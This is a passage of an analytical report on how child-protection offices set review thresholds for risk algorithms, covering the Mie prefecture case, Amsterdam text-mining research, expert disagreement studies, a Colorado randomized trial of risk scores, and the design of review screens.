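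A range like this comes with a list of the questions that would narrow it, although it may look as useless as the eight that staff rejected in the national trial. Mie had promoted its system partly as a way for interviewers to concentrate on the items that change the risk most. AIST also noted that much is still unknown when someone reports abuse.

Some information never reaches the form. The nursery's measurements showed that the girl hardly gained weight in about a year, which moved her from the heavy side of the growth chart towards the thin side. The committee called this an important sign of possible neglect, but the organisations involved never shared the figures. A yes/no answer about her appearance would not have shown the trend.

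### Late scores and stale scores

The committee says that results normally became available only the next day because of how the prefecture ran the system. The developer, AiCAN, replied in April 2024 that its software displays them immediately. Both may be true if the prefecture's own procedures caused the delay. An office that tests a review threshold should therefore measure how long the result takes to reach the person who decides. If staff must decide before it arrives, they need to be able to reopen the case when the result comes back as "pending".

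After the decision, the figure stayed at 39% while the situation changed:

| Date | What happened | Age of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2022 | The girl's continuous absence from nursery begins | 5 months |
| 9 August 2022 | The nursery asks the centre to visit the home | 6 months |
| 7 November 2022 | A case meeting hears that she missed a health check and that a health worker could not meet the family | 9 months |
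| 16 January 2023 | The mother sends her last weekly absence message | 11 months |
| 17 May 2023 | The centre realises that it has not been able to see her for about ten months | 15 months |

(A nursery worker did see her playing at home in late January.)

The score stayed at 39% because staff completed a risk assessment only when they were considering an emergency response or custody. Losing contact with a family therefore led to no new answers and no new score, although it was one of the clearest signs of danger. Running the model again on the old answers would have returned the same 39%. The case needed a rule that lost contact triggers a review whatever the score.

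Mie now has something close to this. According to 三重県's *「子どもを虐待から守る条例」第27条に基づく年次報告書* (2024), centres reassess the risk when a family's circumstances change or a child misses nursery or school without a clear reason. If a child attends neither, someone must see them in person at least once a month. The minimum for some cases used to be once every three months. Under the monthly rule, someone would have had to see the girl by about the middle of August 2022, nine months before she died.

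A fixed expiry date for every score would be simpler than a rule based on lost contact, but it would create more work. Mie's centres handled 2,408 abuse consultations in fiscal year 2022. If all those cases stayed open for a year, reassessing each every three months would take more than 9,600 assessments. The lost-contact rule concentrates the work on children whom nobody has seen.

Such a rule also has to require a visit at which someone sees the child. The nursery had asked for a home visit in August 2022 and told the centre again in December that it was worried. The centre responded by checking that the girl's older sister was attending school. A reviewer who only reread the file would have had the same information as the staff.

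## When the experts who review cases disagree

*Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse*, by Amrit, Paauw and colleagues, describes a computer model from an early experiment in text mining, which searches large amounts of writing for patterns. A child-abuse officer in Amsterdam re-read 29 files on which the model and her colleagues had disagreed, and she sided with the model in 22. Her answers change the model's apparent error rate so much that a threshold based on the original records could be badly wrong.

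### A model trained on doctors' notes

Amsterdam's child health department sees each child about 15 times before the age of four. Amrit and colleagues used its records on 13,170 children born in 2010, including the short notes that doctors and nurses wrote after each visit. Staff had labelled 657 of the children (5%) as presumably abused. The department estimates that these were only 25% to 30% of the children who should have had the label. Some staff left it off because they feared being wrong and losing the parents' trust, and others acted on their suspicion without recording it.

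The best version averaged the probabilities from two models, one that read the notes and one that used other records, such as the mother's age and the care the family had received. It found 87% of the labelled children, but only 19% of the children it flagged had the label.

Amrit and colleagues don't give a cut-off. They mainly tuned the models to rank labelled children above the others, which doesn't determine where to draw the line. But their training data implied one. The models did poorly when trained on the real mix of about 19 unlabelled children to each labelled one, so the researchers used equal numbers instead. If such a model flags children at a stated probability of 50%, the usual default, a child right at that cut-off has only about a 5% real chance of having the label. Using a 5% cut-off means treating one missed child as being as bad as 19 false alarms. Amrit and colleagues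 don't discuss whether that ratio is right.

### What the officer's answers change

The officer wrote the department's policy on recording suspected abuse. She read a random sample of 20 supposed false alarms, cases in which the model had flagged a child whom staff had not labelled. In 13 cases she said staff should have recorded presumed abuse. Five more left room for doubt, but she would have recorded them too. The other two children had autism and a severe speech delay. She also read nine supposed misses. Five were real misses, and in the other four her colleagues had wrongly presumed abuse.

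Full counts are available only for a simpler model, which used the 100 most common words in the notes. Applying the officer's rates to that model's 7,300 test cases gives a rough idea of the effect. The last column also assumes that 5% of the children marked by neither the model nor the staff should have had the label, but this figure is invented.

| | By the records | After the officer's corrections | With 5% of unmarked children added |
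|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among 1,715 flagged children | 1,439 (84%) | 144 (8%) | 144 (8%) |
| Wrong among 5,585 children not flagged | 56 (1.0%) | 31 (0.6%) | 308 (5.5%) |

An office that relied on the records would raise the cut-off, because five flags in six look like false alarms. But the officer would say that staff had good reason to worry about most of the children the office would no longer flag.

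The second row matters more for missed abuse. The officer's corrections lower the error rate among unflagged children, but she read only files where the model and the staff disagreed. Another 5,529 children had neither a flag nor a label, and nobody checked their files. An office that re-reads only disagreements can't find abuse that both the model and the staff missed.

Wrong labels also make a low error rate harder to prove. A 1% limit requires 299 cases without an error, and if 1% of the reference labels are wrong, even a perfect program has only a 5% chance of matching all 299 labels.

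The officer's figures are also uncertain because her samples were small. The true share of supposed false alarms that deserve the label could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and the share of supposed misses that were wrongly labeled could be from 14% to 79%. Her 90% figure implies that about 1,600 of the 7,300 test children should have had the label, but the department's estimate implies 1,100 to 1,330. Counting only her 13 clear cases gives about 1,240, which is within the department's range, so the conflict comes from the five doubtful cases.

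The officer who reviewed the 29 files may have a lower bar for suspicion than her colleagues, and she saw the model's predictions along with the files. Amrit and colleagues say that one person's opinion can't validate a model trained on the judgments of about 500 professionals, and that they consulted her mainly to help staff accept the system. Having a second officer review the same files would have shown how much the result depended on her.

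The department then added the model to its software as a pop-up warning. Doctors can respond to each warning, and the model retrains on their responses. If the doctors disagree about what counts as abuse, the model will retrain on conflicting responses.

### How often specialists agree

In *Variability in expert assessments of child physical abuse likelihood*, Lindberg, Lindsell and Shapiro (2008) asked 22 paediatricians with substantial experience of suspected physical abuse to rate the same cases. Each watched a recorded presentation of the facts, as in a team conference, and rated the likelihood of abuse on several scales. Their ratings varied widely for most cases, but they agreed most on the cases that worried the group most. Using a scale with an example for each category reduced the variation by 18% to 23%, and a child protection office could easily adopt such a scale.

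A panel of nine injury specialists agreed much more closely on more than 2,000 cases, according to UofL News' *Researchers find expert panel reliable and accurate in identifying injuries*. *Classifying injuries in young children as abusive or accidental* gives a kappa of 0.91 for their decisions on whether to report a case. The panel's combined answer was almost always right in cases where other evidence had established what happened.

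The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. The panel rated injured children from an emergency department, where many accidents are presumably easy to recognise. Lindberg and colleagues used cases already referred to a hospital's child abuse team. Such referrals are mixed, and *Child abuse pediatricians assess a low likelihood of abuse* (Johnson, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that child abuse paediatricians rated abuse as unlikely in half of the 2,890 consultations it examined. Pending cases are more like these referrals than like injuries in general, so an office should expect less agreement than the panel reached.

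Experts can also disagree when they feel sure. *Can metaphyseal variations in the distal femurs and proximal tibias be distinguished* tested whether radiologists could tell a type of fracture linked to abuse from harmless variations in growing bones. Paediatric radiologists had low confidence or gave no diagnosis in 16% of their readings, and radiologists who mainly treat adults did so in 20%. The researchers set those readings aside, much as a review threshold would. In the remaining readings, agreement between pairs of radiologists still averaged a kappa of only 0.61, ranging from 0.45 to 0.84.

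Agreement is useful to measure because it limits how accurate reviewers can be. When two reviewers give different answers, at most one of them is right. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed

$$\frac{1 + \text{share of cases on which they agree}}{2}$$

If two reviewers agree on 70% of cases, their average accuracy is at most 85%, and lower if they sometimes make the same mistake. For counsellors to reach the 90% accuracy that Moon and colleagues assumed, they would have to agree on at least 80% of pending sessions. An office can check whether they agree that often by giving the same sessions to two counsellors, even if it never learns the correct answers.

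### How likely is "reasonable suspicion"?

Two doctors can agree on the evidence and still give different answers because they disagree about how much suspicion justifies a report. American law sets the reporting threshold at "reasonable suspicion" without giving a probability. Benjamin Levi and colleagues asked 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania what the phrase meant. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, later put the same questions to 1,581 paediatricians in Germany, where the law uses a similar phrase but doesn't oblige doctors to report.

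| | Pennsylvania | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse must be at least 50% likely | 68.5% | 78.2% |
| Most common answer | 50% | 80% |
| Abuse must be among the three likeliest explanations | 48.1% | 63.0% |
| Abuse may rank below fifth | 22.7% | 12.4% |

Doctors who agree on how likely a child's injury is to be abuse can still disagree about whether to report it. At most 31.5% of Pennsylvania doctors would report an injury they considered 40% likely to be abuse. Two randomly chosen doctors there who both gave that estimate could therefore make opposite decisions up to 43% of the time.

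Many doctors also contradicted themselves. An explanation that ranks third can't be more than one-third likely, because the two above it must be at least as probable. Yet most doctors asked for a probability of at least 50%, and most also accepted a rank between second and fifth. In the two countries combined, doctors' answers to one question explained only 31% of the variation in their answers to the other.

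The German survey had a response rate of 9%, compared with 60% in Pennsylvania, and took place about 15 years later, so the gap between the countries may not be real. Responses varied more within each country than between them. Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to remove this variation. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting* (Levi and Whitehead, 2008) also found wide variation among clinical and research experts on child abuse.

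An office should therefore ask reviewers for a probability as well as a decision. If two reviewers say 35% and 40% but only one would report, the office needs a clearer rule for when to report. If they say 10% and 80%, it needs to find out what each saw in the file. A program trained only on their yes/no answers can't distinguish these two situations.

### Learning from cases where experts would agree

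Most offices have only one decision per case, so they can't measure agreement directly. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate it from past decisions and use it to improve the training labels. They tested the method on calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County from before the county had a screening tool. It works in four steps:

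1. A model learns to predict from the county's records whether a screener would have a call investigated. The method keeps the calls for which the predicted chance is below 5% or above 95%.
2. The software estimates how each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. It drops calls where a few screeners dominate the prediction or where screeners pull it in different directions.
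3. For the remaining calls, the screener's decision becomes the training label. All other calls keep the recorded outcome, which is whether the child was removed from home within two years.
4. A new model learns from this mixture of labels.

The second step is necessary because screeners work different shifts and receive different calls. If one person handles nearly all the calls of a certain kind and always dismisses them, the first model will predict dismissal with high confidence. That confidence reflects one person's habit, which other screeners might not share.

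Screeners' decisions can add information because many children at risk stay at home while their families receive help, and because the records contain no outcome for calls that nobody investigated. If screeners always dismiss a certain kind of call, their decisions are the only information about it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014 and repeated the test on ten random splits of the data. They compared the models on the quarter of investigated calls that each scored highest. The model trained only on removals was good at finding children whom a court later removed, but it often missed families who received services or whose allegations the investigator confirmed. A model trained only on screeners' decisions was better at finding those families and worse at predicting removals. The mixed-label model found considerably more of those families than the removal model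 did, and it predicted removals about as well.

They also tested an earlier model by Madras and colleagues that learns to defer a case to a human when the human is more likely to predict the recorded outcome correctly. It matched the mixed-label model on removals but did significantly worse on confirmed allegations and services. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the deferral model is optimized only for the recorded outcome. But it shows that a system can defer efficiently and still miss children who need help if its developers choose too narrow an outcome.

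De-Arteaga and colleagues also propose a deferral model, which sends human experts the cases on which they would probably agree with each other. A "pending" rule normally does the reverse and sends people the hard cases. The deferral model makes sense where experts know something that the outcome doesn't record, but it leaves the program to decide the cases that divide them. An office could combine the two by letting staff decide cases where they are consistent and gathering more information where both staff and the program are unsure.

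However, the method can't identify which cases divide experts. A screener's decision may be hard to predict because the caller said something that isn't in the records, and every screener who heard it might have decided the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from predictable decisions.

### When experts agree and are wrong

The mixed labels help only if, in the cases where experts agree, their decisions are closer to the truth than the recorded outcome is. Hotline data can't confirm this, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority. The table shows the chance that each model scores a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't:

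| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on expert decisions | Learns to defer | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for most patients, guess for the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.767 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.774 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.776 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.774 | 0.602 |

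The method still works when only some experts hold a prejudice, or when all of them act on it only some of the time, because their decisions are then too unpredictable to replace the recorded outcomes. If every expert always makes the same mistake, the method treats the mistake as expert knowledge and the model becomes much worse.

A large change in how often the model selects each group can be a warning sign. In the last simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 in the other biased simulations. On the hotline data, 50.0% of the highest-scored calls involved a Black child under the mixed labels and 48.8% under the removal labels, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This small difference doesn't prove that the screeners were fair, because the removal labels may contain a similar bias.

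Doctors also make shared mistakes in practice. *Knowledge of Child Abuse and Neglect among General Practitioners and Pediatricians* describes a test in which 70 trainee doctors had to say whether injuries were suspicious. Nearly all (94%) recognised a handprint-shaped bruise as suspicious, but 71% were also suspicious of tiny skin bleeds caused by vomiting, and 70% were suspicious of a bite mark from another child. A program trained on the answers most of them agreed on would flag those skin bleeds as suspicious too.

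*Divergent interpretations of child abuse in legal judgments* compares medical opinions in 30 court judgments. In the three acquittals, the treating doctors and the court-appointed doctors had all favoured a diagnosis of abuse. A forensic examiner disagreed in one case, and the other two judgments include no forensic opinion. An acquittal doesn't prove that there was no abuse, so we can't be certain that the doctors were wrong.

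### What to do when a case is ambiguous to everyone

A second reviewer mainly helps to find cases that need more work. If two reviewers each err independently in 10% of cases, they disagree in 18% and are both wrong in only 1%. An office with 80 pending cases a month would need 80 extra readings and then have about 14 disagreements to resolve. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers read the same transcript and miss the same thing.

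A panel that votes strengthens whatever most of its members already believe. Suppose three of the trainee doctors, chosen at random, judge an injury separately and the majority decides:

| Injury | One doctor is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Handprint-shaped bruise | 94% | 99% |
| Linear bruises, suggesting abuse | 64% | 71% |
| Skin bleeds from vomiting | 29% | 20% |

The majority is still wrong 29% of the time about the linear bruises, which divide the doctors most. For the bleeds from vomiting, voting makes the common mistake more frequent. Discussion can do better than voting if one member knows about such bleeds and explains them to the others. Lindberg and colleagues recommend peer review or a team with several kinds of expertise for these assessments. Berthold and colleagues consider it an open question whether teams would apply the reporting threshold more consistently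 than individuals.

A second reader or a panel cannot supply a deciding fact that is missing from the file. *Implementation of the Dutch expertise centre for child abuse* (van Rijn, Affourtit and colleagues, 2019) describes a national centre in the Netherlands where paediatric and forensic doctors examine physical findings together. The centre expresses its conclusions as likelihood ratios, which show how much more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. If an injury is nine times as probable under abuse as under an accident, a prior chance of 50% rises to 90%, but a prior chance of 10% rises only to 50%. Two professionals can therefore accept the same medical finding and still disagree because they judge the family's situation differently, and the likelihood ratio helps them see that this is the source of their disagreement.

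The centre received 761 requests in about four years, so an office could send only a small share of its pending cases to a service like this. For the others, more fact-finding may simply mean seeing the child again. *Management of child maltreatment suspicions in general practice* (Merrild, Kjeldsen and Milidou, 2023) reports a survey of 1,252 Danish family doctors, 83% of whom would rather talk to a colleague before reporting a suspicion. The share was 89% in group practices but 58% among doctors working alone, who may need a way to reach a colleague.

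One doctor told the researchers about a boy who seemed "off" for no obvious reason. He saw the boy several more times and asked another doctor to see him, but neither found enough for a report. Other doctors refer such children to a hospital, where staff can observe them for longer than a ten-minute appointment allows.

If reviewers still disagree, the office should record the case as unresolved, note which fact would settle it, and set a deadline for someone to see the child. It should also leave the case out of the yes/no data it uses to calculate the threshold until that fact is known.

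## How an algorithm's output changes the reviewer's decision

The formulas for setting a threshold treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but it can depend on what the screen shows. Seeing a score may remind staff of something in a family's history, and seeing a wrong prediction may lead them away from the right answer. A randomized trial in Colorado tested how a risk score affects child protection teams. Two online experiments tested what people should see when a model makes no decision, though neither involved child protection.

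### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran in a large Colorado county, probably Larimer, from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which new referrals to investigate. The trial randomly assigned each household, at its first referral, to have a score or not, and the household kept that assignment if it was referred again. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals.

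A team first heard the caller's full account, and then one member opened the tool, which displayed scores for only about half the households. In those cases, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score most prominent. A chart showed how often children with each score enter foster care within two years, from under 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for 20. The team then discussed the referral until everyone agreed. Staff didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases that had one.

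Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They had registered six kinds of visit in advance as signs of possible maltreatment. The table gives visits per 1,000 children, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Kind of hospital visit | Without scores | Change with scores | 95% interval |
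|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 543 | −69 | −153 to +15 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 | −71 to +3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 | −49 to +17 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 79 | −34 | −69 to +1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | −12 to +2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | −9 to +5 |

Visits fell in all six categories, but each category's interval includes zero. Injury visits, for example, fell by 21%, with an interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The main result is a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an index that averages the six categories, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.099. Grimon and Mills had not registered this index in advance. A simpler count of visits in any of the categories fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.10.

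The clearest effect was on the children with the most harm. The share of children in the worst 1% of the whole sample was 1.5% without scores and 0.6% with them (p = 0.004), although this comparison wasn't registered in advance either. A benefit seems likely, but it could be much smaller than the estimated 21%. The trial found no clear effect on new referrals or removals from home, and it was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

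### Why the teams did better

Seeing the score changed which children the teams investigated. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it didn't.

The meeting notes offer a possible explanation. Teams with a score were about 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 6.5% more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The tool summarised a family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff could spend less effort on piecing together the history and more on checking whether something had changed. They can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, would have had the same effect.

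Almost all the benefit came from referrals where the notes contained a sign of doubt, such as "unclear" or a question mark. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in these referrals and not at all in the others. This is encouraging for pending cases, but the doubt was the team's, not the model's. About half of the referrals had such a sign, which is far more than most offices could send to review.

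### The team compared with the algorithm alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated one instead. They ranked the children in the group without scores and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%. This leaves four kinds of case:

- If the team and the algorithm would both investigate, or both not investigate, the child's recorded outcome stands.
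- If only the team investigated, the simulation assumes that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- If only the algorithm would have investigated, the simulation subtracts an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, but never lets the harm fall below that of a child with no hospital visits.

The second assumption favours the algorithm, because it lets the algorithm cancel an investigation without harming anyone. Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated algorithm unless the assumed benefit of an investigation was very large. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. The simulation therefore gives no reason to replace the team, but it is weaker evidence than a real comparison would be.

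Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should make investigations compulsory at the highest scores, much as Allegheny County does by default. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 above with it. Teams using the tool had therefore already achieved, through their own choices, most of what a compulsory rule could have.

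The simulated algorithm would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm.

### Doubts about applying the result elsewhere

The Colorado teams knew the allegation, which the tool did not use, so the teams and the tool could each add something to the decision. Grimon and Mills think that keeping some information for staff alone may have been essential. A counsellor who reads the same transcript that a counselling program like CACAD analyses has no such extra information.

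Working in teams may matter too, since a lone reviewer has no colleagues to question a score. The county is also wealthier than average, and only 170 of the children in the trial were Black. When teams couldn't see the scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with below-median scores. The gap disappeared when teams could see the scores. The scores may have reduced bias, or low scores may have wrongly reassured staff. There was no detectable rise in harm, but some of the groups compared had only a few dozen children.

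The evaluation's final sample leaves out about a third of the randomized children, some because a software fault had overwritten their assignment, though the two groups still look alike on their recorded characteristics. An error in the statistical calculation led an earlier draft to report a highly significant reduction in health disparities. The corrected reductions are large but uncertain. The evaluation belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, so a repeat by an unconnected group would be valuable.

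### Whether to show the model's guess

When a case becomes pending, the program still has a preferred answer, and the office must decide whether the reviewer should see it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 online participants. Each looked at 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether an animal was present. A model had declined to decide all 80, and its guess was wrong for half of them. Participants sometimes saw the guess, sometimes a message that the model had deferred, sometimes both and sometimes neither:

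| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

(The figures in the right-hand column follow from the published averages.)

In the study by Bondi and colleagues, people did best when they were told that the model had deferred but weren't shown its guess. The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure how long each answer took. In a real queue the model has deferred every case, so reviewers would always see the message, and it might lose its effect after a few days. The harm from showing the guess seems more likely to last.

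The participants also struggled with the same pictures as the model. Without seeing the model's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures it had right and 50.5% of those it had wrong, which is no better than chance. Volunteers who labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers deliberately included many pictures the model had wrong, but it shows why an office shouldn't assume that reviewers will be as accurate on pending cases as on ordinary ones.

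In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues asked 108 online participants whether each of 30 short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as one that asked only for good quality. One group got correct suggestions for these ten from a simulated system and labelled 76% of them correctly. A second group got no suggestions for the ten and labelled 69% correctly, while a third got wrong suggestions and labelled 42% correctly. In the third group, 56% said that the system had not influenced them, so asking reviewers whether they rely on a program won't show whether they do.

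Participants rated the system that withheld suggestions when it was uncertain about as competent and trustworthy as the others. But each group had only about 36 people, so a difference of half a point on the seven-point scale could have gone undetected.

Both experiments suggest that a wrong guess does more harm than a right one does good. In the wildlife test, showing only the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If the guess is right in a share $a$ of pending cases, showing it helps only if

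$$5.1\,a > 8.7\,(1-a)$$

This requires $a$ to be above 63%. The model was right about only 58% of all the pictures it deferred, so it was better to hide its guesses. The same calculation for the laptop and jacket phrases, with a gain of 7 points and a loss of 27, gives a threshold of 79%.

By this measure, whether to show reviewers CACAD's labels would depend on the threshold. Its detection model got 60% of the 20 least certain sessions completely right, which is below both limits. In the next 100 it got 82% to 85% right, so showing its labels there might help slightly. Trained counsellors could react very differently from online volunteers, and the two wildlife experts who took Bondi and colleagues' test showed a somewhat different pattern. The limits therefore only justify testing the screen with and without labels before choosing a version.

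### Copying the guess and trusting the missing flag

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight. In the two experiments, people showed it by copying a displayed guess. Professionals show it too. Bondi and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they received incorrect advice. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners' decisions followed the correct risk scores more closely than the faulty scores they were shown.

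Reviewers may also relax about cases that the program did not flag. Moon and colleagues want counsellors to be able to follow every CACAD session, so a counsellor could notice an error even in a session that isn't pending. Suppose that counsellors who follow all 321 test sessions without any flags would notice half of the 30 errors. The program then flags the 20 least certain sessions, which contain eight errors, and counsellors review these with 90% accuracy. Here is what happens to the total (the shares of errors noticed are invented):

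| | Errors left in the 20 sessions | Errors left in the other 301 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, half of errors noticed | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Flags, half still noticed elsewhere | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Flags, a quarter noticed elsewhere | 2 | 16.5 | 18.5 |

The flags help only if counsellors keep paying attention to the unflagged sessions. If they notice fewer than about 41% of the errors in those sessions, down from 50%, the office would do better without flags. The published CACAD results can't show this effect because they are calculated as if nobody looks at the sessions the program decides.

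### A summary that comes before the evidence

A reviewer can depend on a program that gives no score. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Its triage staff now receive an AI-written summary with each referral from its online portal, according to the service's October 2026 entry in the government's register of algorithms, quoted in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026). The summary appears when a caseworker first opens the case, and each point cites the document it came from. About 16 caseworkers use the summaries for some 1,200 cases a month, and they still make every decision.

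The entry lists over-reliance as a risk, with training, guidance, compulsory reading of the source documents, management oversight and quality checks as remedies. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling staff to rely on the tool less. He is more worried about omissions than invented facts. The software checks whether the summary agrees with the passages it retrieved, but neither this check nor a caseworker following every citation can find a page the software never retrieved.

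The procedure protects adults from a wrong summary better than it protects children. Before the service bars someone, that person sees the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a mistake. If staff close a case at triage because the summary left something out, nobody gets a similar chance to correct it. Triage may correspond to the initial case assessment in DBS guidance, where a case proceeds only if it meets the criteria.

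Testing included about 140 real cases, and Illingworth says no accuracy figure has been published. Even if none of the summaries of those cases had a serious omission, the true rate of serious omissions could be as high as 2.1% at the 95% confidence level, or about 25 cases a month. The tool also has no "pending" answer. It could at least list the documents it did not use, so the caseworker knows what to read first.

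### Designing the review screen

For a pending case, the safest starting point is to tell the reviewer that the program's result was inconclusive and to hide its prediction. Both measures have experimental support, though not from child protection. The remaining choices are when to reveal the prediction, how much to explain and how to check the reviewers.

In a blind first judgement, the reviewer reads the file and records a probability of abuse before the program displays anything else. This keeps at least one opinion independent of the program. Bondi and colleagues cite research in which "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept a suggestion, reduced over-reliance on AI. A blind judgement is one form of cognitive forcing, and it takes little extra time because the reviewer has to read the file anyway.

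After recording a first judgement, the reviewer can see the program's score and revise that judgement. The Colorado teams similarly heard the allegation before they saw the score, but they did not record a decision in between. The trial did not compare this order with any other.

If the office records the reviewer's judgement both before and after seeing the program's output, it can count how often the program changes a reviewer's mind and whether the change is right. Suppose reviewers change 20 answers, 12 for the better and eight for the worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the office needs many more changed answers to tell whether the program helps.

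Reviewers should not see the model's own confidence unless it is well calibrated, and Qwen's was not in the Korean test. A counsellor who sees "98%" has little reason to look further. Showing the observed error rate for similar sessions would be less misleading.

The screen could show why a case was referred, for example because the neglect result was uncertain, without showing which way the result leaned. That directs the reviewer to the right questions, such as how often there was no dinner. The Colorado notes suggest that a tool can change what staff discuss, but the teams received no explanation of the scores, so the trial doesn't show whether giving reasons helps. A reason could also narrow the reviewer's attention too much. If the neglect result is uncertain and the emotional abuse result is wrong but rated as highly certain, a reviewer who checks only neglect will miss the error. The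 reviewer should therefore assess all four types of abuse before seeing the reason.

An office can mix old cases that later evidence has settled into the review queue, without telling reviewers which they are. This is a design in its own right and also a way to measure the other designs. An office with 80 pending cases a month could add four known ones, or 48 a year. If reviewers get 43 of them right, their measured accuracy is about 90%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 97%. That interval is too wide to distinguish the 80% and 90% accurate counsellors in the Korean calculations. With 90 right out of 100, it narrows to about 82% to 95%, which rules out 80%.

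When an office tests reviewers with old cases whose answers are settled, it should include some that the program got wrong. If the screen shows the program's guess, the office can measure copying directly by comparing reviewers' accuracy on these cases with and without the guess. If staff still look at cases the program did not flag, the office should mix settled cases in with those too, to find out whether staff have stopped reading carefully. Settled cases tend to have unusually strong evidence, so reviewers may do better on them than on a typical pending case. The office also has to make sure that no one contacts the families in these old files again by mistake.
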